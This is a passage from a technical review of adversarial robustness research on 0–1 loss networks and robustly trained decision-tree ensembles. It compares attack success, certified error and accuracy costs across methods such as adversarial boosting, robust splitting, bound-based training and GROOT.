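|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 | 81.1 | 88.7 | 84.2 |
| Linear SVM | 0 | 41.3 | 0.5 | 70.1 |
| Linear 0–1 model | 76.0 | 0.8 | 86.0 | 84.5 |
| Ordinary network | 0 | 43.5 | 0.4 | 63.7 |
| 0–1 network | 81.7 | 80.0 | 88.5 | 66.9 |

Adversarial examples transferred easily between the SVM and the ordinary network, much less easily to the 0–1 models, and hardly at all from the 0–1 models. Despite this poor transfer, a direct attack cut the linear 0–1 model's accuracy to 0.8%. The model's loss has no useful gradient for training, but an attacker can still use its weights to work out whether to raise or lower each pixel's value.

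Examples made on the linear 0–1 model must have failed against the SVM because attacks on the two models push pixels in different directions. Both linear attacks moved every pixel by the full budget, so stopping just past a threshold can't explain the failure. Xue and colleagues give two reasons for the different directions. A badly misclassified outlier can tilt an SVM's boundary, while 0–1 loss counts it as one mistake however far off it is. Many different boundaries also make nearly the same number of mistakes, so attacks on even two 0–1 models can push in different directions. In a separate test, examples made on a linear 0–1 surrogate were ineffective against a 0–1 target trained from the same random seed.

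Transfer was stronger on the MNIST digits, where the examples made on the SVM cut the linear 0–1 model's accuracy to 8.1%. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the small number of outliers in MNIST, but the budget was also almost five times as large.

The 0–1 network's resistance to direct attack is less convincing. It kept 66.9% under direct attack but only 63.7% on examples made against the ordinary network. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 69.5% and 42.3%. When a transferred attack beats a direct one, it can be a sign that the direct attack is weak, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be. Their direct attack moves the pixels against the weights of one hidden unit at a time and doesn't look for a change that flips several units together.

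The 0–1 network did better against attacks made with a trained surrogate. In one test on the same two classes, a vote of 32 such networks kept 58% accuracy, while a vote of 32 ordinary networks kept 7%. But the researchers point out that this doesn't show robustness to black-box attacks that need no surrogate.

In *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* (2020), HopSkipJump needed an average L2 change of 2.23 to fool the 0–1 networks and 0.86 to fool the ordinary ones on four images, although the 0–1 networks were easier to fool on one of the four. On a fifth image, an older attack needed a change of 10.58 to fool the 0–1 networks, while HopSkipJump needed only 2.21. The smallest change that would fool them could be smaller still, as it was for boosted trees.

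Later work by the same group partly upheld the findings. In *Gradient free sign activation zero one loss neural networks* (2021), Xue tested the PGD attack on all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The ordinary networks kept about 1% accuracy or less, while the 0–1 networks kept between 8% and 73%. On larger photographs from the STL10 dataset, the 0–1 networks kept between 0% and 27%, and on some pairs they did much worse than the ordinary ones, such as 1.8% compared with 24.9% on one pair.

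*Accuracy of white box and black box adversarial attacks* (2023) reports an average accuracy of 31% for the 0–1 networks on CIFAR-10 under PGD. Accuracy fell to nearly 0% for networks with the same ±1 units but an ordinary loss, and for networks trained by trial and error with smooth units and an ordinary loss. The paper concludes that the 0–1 loss provides the protection. But the comparison networks with ±1 units were trained with an approximate gradient, which could also guide an attacker. The 0–1 networks were not trained this way, so their 31% could partly reflect a weak attack.

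Adversarial examples made on ordinary networks transferred fully to the comparison networks with ±1 units and an ordinary loss. Those units are as non-differentiable as a tree's comparisons, so non-differentiability didn't prevent transfer here. How a model was trained and which decision boundary it learned mattered more.

The group also tested text models. Xue and Roshan (2024), in *Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks*, used an attack that replaces important words with similar ones until the model misclassifies the text. On film reviews, it cut the accuracy of a forest of eight trees from 77% to 11% and that of an ordinary network from 85% to 0%, but that of a vote of eight 0–1 networks only from 82% to 51%. Xue and Roshan suggest that the attack was less effective against the vote because it relies on probabilities, and eight votes give only a rough probability.

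The accuracy of a convolutional version of the 0–1 network fell from 84.9% to 0.2% on the same reviews. When Xue and Roshan changed how the network combined information from different parts of the text, it kept 67.9% accuracy. Both versions had ±1 units, 0–1 loss and eight votes, so these features alone were not enough to make a model robust.

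## Training experiments that make trees robust

Researchers can test whether the lack of a useful gradient protects trees by changing only the training. An ensemble trained to resist evasion is still a sum of trees with a gradient of zero almost everywhere, like an ordinary one. If its decision boundary is much farther from the inputs than the ordinary ensemble's, the gradient can't be the reason. Researchers have run this experiment several times, mainly to make trees safer.

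### Adversarial boosting

Kantchelian and colleagues made an early attempt to make boosted trees robust in 2016 with a method they called adversarial boosting. In each boosting round, a fast attack alters all 11,876 training images of 2s and 6s to make the current ensemble's score as wrong as possible. It can change up to 28 pixels per image, each by any amount. The next tree then trains on both the original and altered images, all with their correct labels. Over 1,000 rounds, the model trained on more than 11 million altered images, but never on more than 24,000 images at once.

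The attack is fast because a tree's output is constant between thresholds, so changing one pixel can produce only a limited number of different scores. At each step, the attack goes through each tree once to find which leaves a one-pixel change can reach, then makes the most damaging change.

The hardened model needed trees six comparisons deep instead of four, and its test error was 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the original. It was harder to evade under L0 than any of the seven models in the original comparison, including the RBF-SVM, but under L1, L2 and L∞ it was easier to evade than the original boosted trees.

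The exact solver had not finished after a day on the hardened model, so Kantchelian and colleagues reported the best evasions it found within an hour. The true minimum distances may be shorter, so the losses in robustness under L1, L2 and L∞ are certain, but the gain under L0 may be smaller than reported.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the method failed under the other norms because boosting never revises earlier trees. The first trees don't learn from attacks on later versions of the model, but they stay in the model and weaken it. In a neural network, adversarial training keeps updating the whole model.

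The choice of norm probably matters more. An attacker who can change a pixel by any amount crosses a threshold at 0.01 as easily as one at 0.5, so training on such attacks does not reward moving thresholds away from the data. Andriushchenko and Hein later trained boosted trees, also round by round, on examples from an L∞ attack. On the same two digits, robust test error at an L∞ budget of 0.3 fell from 89.6% to 15.1%.

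### Scoring splits under attack

Chen and colleagues changed how the algorithm chooses splits. Robust splitting picks the split that scores best after an attacker has moved the training points, whereas ordinary training scores splits on the points where they are. This is how it would avoid the fragile horizontal split in their ten-point example.

Only points within ε of the threshold can change sides. If there are 16 of them, the attacker has 65,536 ways to arrange them, too many to check for every candidate split. Chen and colleagues therefore check four cases: no point moves, all the nearby points go left, they all go right, and they all switch sides. The lowest of the four scores is the split's robust score.

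Suppose a node holds 10 positive and 10 negative points. Split A separates them perfectly, but 8 of the 10 points on each side are close to the threshold. Split B puts 2 points of each class on the wrong side, but no point is close to its threshold. In a simplified version of XGBoost's score, a side with P positive and N negative points contributes (P − N)²/(P + N).

| Movement of nearby points | Split A | Split B |
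|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 7.2 |
| All go left | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| All go right | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| Swap sides | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Ordinary training chooses A, while robust splitting chooses B. The four cases don't always include the worst one. In this example, an attacker could reduce A's score to 0 by arranging the points so that each side has equal numbers of both classes. The method therefore provides no guarantee, but it adds little computation to each candidate split.

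On the ten-digit MNIST task, robust splitting raised the average L∞ distance to an adversarial example from 0.072 to 0.373, while accuracy stayed at 98.0%. Both distances come from the heuristic attack, but the exact average on the 2s and 6s also rose, from 0.064 to 0.315, and accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.7%. The distance grew about fivefold in both tasks, although the robust trees have the same zero gradient as the ordinary ones.

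### Exact proofs for boosted stumps

Andriushchenko and Hein replaced the four cases with a calculation that comes with a guarantee. For boosted stumps, it gives the exact worst score an attacker can reach. The score is again a sum of one term per feature, F(x) = g₁(x₁) + … + g_d(x_d). The correct label y is 1 or −1, and the model is right when y·F(x) is positive, so the attacker tries to make this product as small as possible.

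Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can minimise each term on its own:

min y·F(x + δ) = min y·g₁(x₁ + δ₁) + … + min y·g_d(x_d + δ_d),

where every δₖ lies between −ε and ε. Each gₖ is flat between thresholds, so it is enough to check one value in each flat piece within reach. With the thresholds in order, a program can move along the feature and update a running total at each one. Sorting is the slowest step, so for T stumps the whole calculation takes time proportional to T log T. If the result is positive, no attack within the budget can succeed. Otherwise, the feature values that produced it form an adversarial example.

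The method works on the toy fraud detector, which consists of stumps. A payment with amount 0.9 and account age 0.2 gets +1.0 for the amount and +0.5 for the age, for a total score of +1.5. With a budget of 0.15, the fraudster can lower the amount to 0.75, which then contributes +0.4, and raise the age to 0.35, which then contributes −0.3. The lowest possible score is +0.1, so the payment is provably safe from evasion, even though the fraudster can cross two thresholds.

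The same calculation can guide training, because the loss is highest where the score y·F is lowest. For each candidate threshold, the algorithm finds the two stump outputs that minimise the total worst-case loss. This problem is convex and therefore easy to solve. When several neighbouring thresholds are equally good, the algorithm picks the middle one, which tends to leave more room on both sides.

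### A bound for deeper trees

The score of deeper trees doesn't separate by feature, so Andriushchenko and Hein use the simple bound from which Chen and colleagues' faster verification method starts, the sum of each tree's worst reachable leaf:

min [y·f₁(x + δ) + … + y·f_T(x + δ)] ≥ min y·f₁(x + δ) + … + min y·f_T(x + δ).

The bound can be too pessimistic because the trees' worst cases may conflict. Suppose a feature is at 0.5 and an attacker can change it by at most 0.1. One tree lowers the score by 1 if the feature falls below 0.45, and another lowers it by 1 if the feature rises above 0.55. The bound subtracts 2, but the attacker can lower the score by only 1 because the feature can't be in both ranges at once.

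Andriushchenko and Hein trained trees to do well on the bound, which also brought the bound closer to the exact robust error. On the 2s and 6s, the bound couldn't prove an ordinary ensemble safe on any test image, although the exact robust error was 89.6%. For the robustly trained ensemble, the bound was 4.1% and the exact error was 3.8%. After robust training, the attacker can probably reach fewer leaves, so the trees' worst cases conflict less often.

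The table compares four ways of training boosted trees, using the same budgets as the earlier measurements. The last four columns give robust test error.

| Task | Test error without attack, ordinary → trained on the bound | Ordinary | Trained on attacks | Robust splitting | Trained on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.7% → 0.7% | 81.0% | 27.0% | 13.1% | 6.6% |
| Diabetes | 22.7% → 27.3% | 55.2% | 46.8% | 40.3% | 35.7% |
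| RNA sequences | 3.4% → 6.9% | 37.6% | 24.8% | 24.2% | 21.3% |
| Digits, 1 against 5 | 0.1% → 0.2% | 90.7% | 9.0% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| Digits, 2 against 6 | 0.4% → 0.7% | 89.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% | 3.8% |
| Sandals against sneakers | 1.7% → 3.6% | 99.8% | 14.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Traffic signs, speed limit 100 against roadworks | 0.9% → 2.6% | 6.0% | 8.4% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| Traffic signs, speed limit 30 against 70 | 14.2% → 13.8% | 31.4% | 26.7% | 28.8% | 20.9% |

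Training on the bound gave the lowest robust error on all eight tasks. The other two methods did better than ordinary training on seven tasks but made the model easier to evade on the first pair of traffic signs.

The robust trees' diabetes result, 35.7%, is no better than that of a model that always predicts "no diabetes". About 35% of the people in this dataset have diabetes, so such a model would have an error of about 35% and be impossible to evade.

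### Where the thresholds moved

Andriushchenko and Hein plotted the thresholds of three ensembles trained on the 2s and 6s. The ordinary ensemble and the one trained on attacks had many thresholds close to 0 or 1. The ensemble trained on the bound had almost all its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7.

With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 or lower a white one from 1 to 0.7. Neither change crosses a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, and most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white. The boosted trees became robust because their thresholds moved into this range, while their gradient stayed at zero.

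### Certified trees and certified networks

Andriushchenko and Hein also compared their trees with convolutional networks that other researchers had trained for provable robustness. In the table, certified error is the share of test images that a model gets wrong or on which the method can't prove the model robust. The 2026 figures come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma.

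| Task and L∞ budget | Model | Test error without attack | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Boosted trees, 2019 | 2.68% | 12.46% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Best network, 2019 | 1.66% | 8.05% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Best network in 2026 comparison | 1.15% | 6.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Boosted trees, 2019 | 58.46% | 74.69% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best network, 2019 | 50.51% | 67.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best ReLU network in 2026 comparison | 46.31% | 64.16% |
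| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet, best in 2026 comparison | 45.16% | 59.61% |

In 2019, the trees were behind the best network on both tasks but ahead of several others, including one with a certified error of 19.32% on the digits. On Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.1, the trees' certified error was 23.17%, compared with 30.70% for the better of two networks. Andriushchenko and Hein concluded that robust training had restricted the networks so much that they performed about as well as trees that split on one pixel at a time.

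The networks have since pulled ahead, especially on CIFAR-10, where the gap has grown from 7 points to 15. Much of this is due to SortNet, a Lipschitz network, which means its output can't change faster than its input. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls such networks the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for this task and budget.

Progress has been slower for ordinary ReLU networks. The best network of 2019 used interval bound propagation, which passes a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. With better training, the same method now has a certified error of 64.72% on CIFAR-10, almost as low as the best ReLU network's. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) found that gains since the method appeared have been only marginal at larger budgets. They also found that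 researchers commonly tune these networks on the test images, which makes the published results look better than they should.

The comparison also favors neural networks, because image recognition suits convolutional networks. Andriushchenko and Hein designed their tree method mainly for tabular data, for which no standard benchmark of certified networks existed. The tree results date from 2019, and later work on robust trees mostly uses other tasks.

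Robustness is easier to prove for trees than for neural networks. For Andriushchenko and Hein's trees on MNIST, the lower and upper bounds on error under attack were both 12.46%, so no image's status was unknown. For the network with a certified error of 19.32%, attacks succeeded on 7.95% of the images, and the status of about another 11% was unknown.

Interval bound propagation has the same weakness as the bound for trees, but at every layer. Suppose two units both output the input x, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the method treats the units as independent, so for x between 0.4 and 0.6 it gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors can grow from layer to layer, while the bound for trees loses accuracy only once, when it adds up the trees.

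A network can also be robust without anyone being able to prove it. Melis and colleagues trained a network on PGD examples, and it still classified 93.83% of MNIST images correctly under AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks, at a budget of 0.3. But their verification program couldn't prove the network robust on any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

A tree ensemble's discrete structure can therefore make proofs precise and fast to compute, but it doesn't put the decision boundary far from the data. Exact methods can also prove that ordinary trees are unsafe. Using these methods, Andriushchenko and Hein found that ordinary stumps misclassified 99.9% of the 2s and 6s under attack, compared with 9.2% for robust stumps.

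### Later robust trees

*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) introduces GROOT, an algorithm that scores splits directly against the worst case instead of checking four cases. GROOT uses Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed the classes are on each side of a split. A formula gives the number of points an attacker would move to make both sides as mixed as possible.

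Suppose the left side of a split has 30 harmless and 10 malicious examples, and the right side has 70 harmless and 60 malicious ones. Another 30 malicious examples are close enough to the threshold to fall on either side. If only malicious examples can move, the formula puts 20 of them on the left and 10 on the right. Each side is then exactly half malicious, so the split doesn't help separate malicious examples from harmless ones. The calculation takes the same time however many examples can move.

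GROOT also lets the user describe the attacker more realistically, by limiting how much the attacker can change each feature and specifying that some features are fixed or can only increase. Another setting specifies the share of malicious users expected to attempt evasion, so the tree doesn't sacrifice accuracy to guard against rare attacks.

Vos and Verwer tested single trees up to four comparisons deep on 14 datasets, with an L∞ budget of 0.1. Average robust accuracy was 56% for ordinary trees and 77% for GROOT trees. GROOT raised robust accuracy from 34% to 87% on a spam dataset but didn't change it on two others. According to Vos and Verwer, those two datasets have useful features whose values are already far apart.

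Calzavara and colleagues train ensembles that are easy to check. They keep the thresholds of different trees apart so that the trees' worst cases do not conflict, which makes the tree-by-tree bound exact under L∞. Their training program, an extension of LightGBM, keeps a list of forbidden thresholds that grows with each tree, and training may have to stop early because no usable thresholds remain.

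Calzavara and colleagues proved that, even with this restriction, checking these ensembles is NP-hard under L0, L1 and L2, because the attacker must decide how to divide one budget among the trees. Their program is still fast in practice when the budget can take only a few distinct values, as when the attacker can change only a small number of features.

In 2025, Gerlach and colleagues compared several robust methods on tabular data. The table gives accuracy before and after an exact attack, with the budget in brackets.

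| Dataset | Ordinary boosted trees | Boosted trees, robust splitting | Andriushchenko and Hein's method | GROOT forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud (0.00015) | 76% → 3% | 74% → 41% | 78% → 78% | 77% → 76% |
| Malware infections (0.007) | 56% → 45% | 59% → 46% | 60% → 60% | 59% → 58% |
| Radar signals (0.04) | 85% → 80% | 91% → 80% | 92% → 90% | 94% → 92% |
| Wine (0.05) | 93% → 84% | 95% → 87% | 94% → 83% | 97% → 86% |
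| German credit (0.06) | 69% → 66% | 73% → 70% | 73% → 72% | 70% → 69% |
| Adult, income (0.0033) | 81% → 81% | 85% → 85% | 85% → 85% | 85% → 84% |

The most striking result is on card fraud, where ordinary boosted trees collapsed but two other methods lost at most one point. This suggests that the task itself isn't fragile. Gerlach and colleagues caution that part of the two methods' success could come from predicting the most common class too often. Robust splitting helped much less, and they don't know why.

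On the fraud data, the GROOT forest took 2.5 seconds to train, about as long as ordinary boosted trees, while Andriushchenko and Hein's method took 47 minutes. But forests generally took about ten times as long as boosted trees to verify.

### The cost in accuracy

Robust training can be almost free, as when Rajhans and Khawarev retrained their phishing model on Square Attack examples, but the cost depends on the data. These are Chen and colleagues' results for robust splitting, with distances from the heuristic attack:

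| Dataset | Accuracy | Average L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | 98.0% → 98.0% | 0.072 → 0.373 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.3% → 90.3% | 0.049 → 0.156 |
| Webspam | 99.2% → 98.3% | 0.024 → 0.049 |
| Forest cover | 87.7% → 84.7% | 0.061 → 0.081 |
| HIGGS | 76.0% → 70.9% | 0.014 → 0.022 |
| RNA sequences | 96.5% → 88.0% | 0.053 → 0.062 |

Distance increased most on the digits, with no loss of accuracy, probably because thresholds can move into the empty middle of the brightness range. On HIGGS and the RNA data, distance increased only slightly, and accuracy fell by 5.1 and 8.5 points. If the values of a feature are close together, any threshold between them is near some of them, so the algorithm must either use a split that small changes to the input can cross or give up a useful one. Chen and colleagues also had to use deeper trees on some datasets to keep accuracy close to the ordinary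 model's.

Training networks to be robust also lowers their accuracy, and training them so that their robustness can be proved lowers it further. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 73.55% without attack and 41.99% under AutoAttack. Their certified network, with the same architecture, had 53.69% and 36.69%. By contrast, Andriushchenko and Hein's trees trained on the bound had a lower robust error than those trained on attacks on all eight tasks, and were also more accurate without an attack on five of them.
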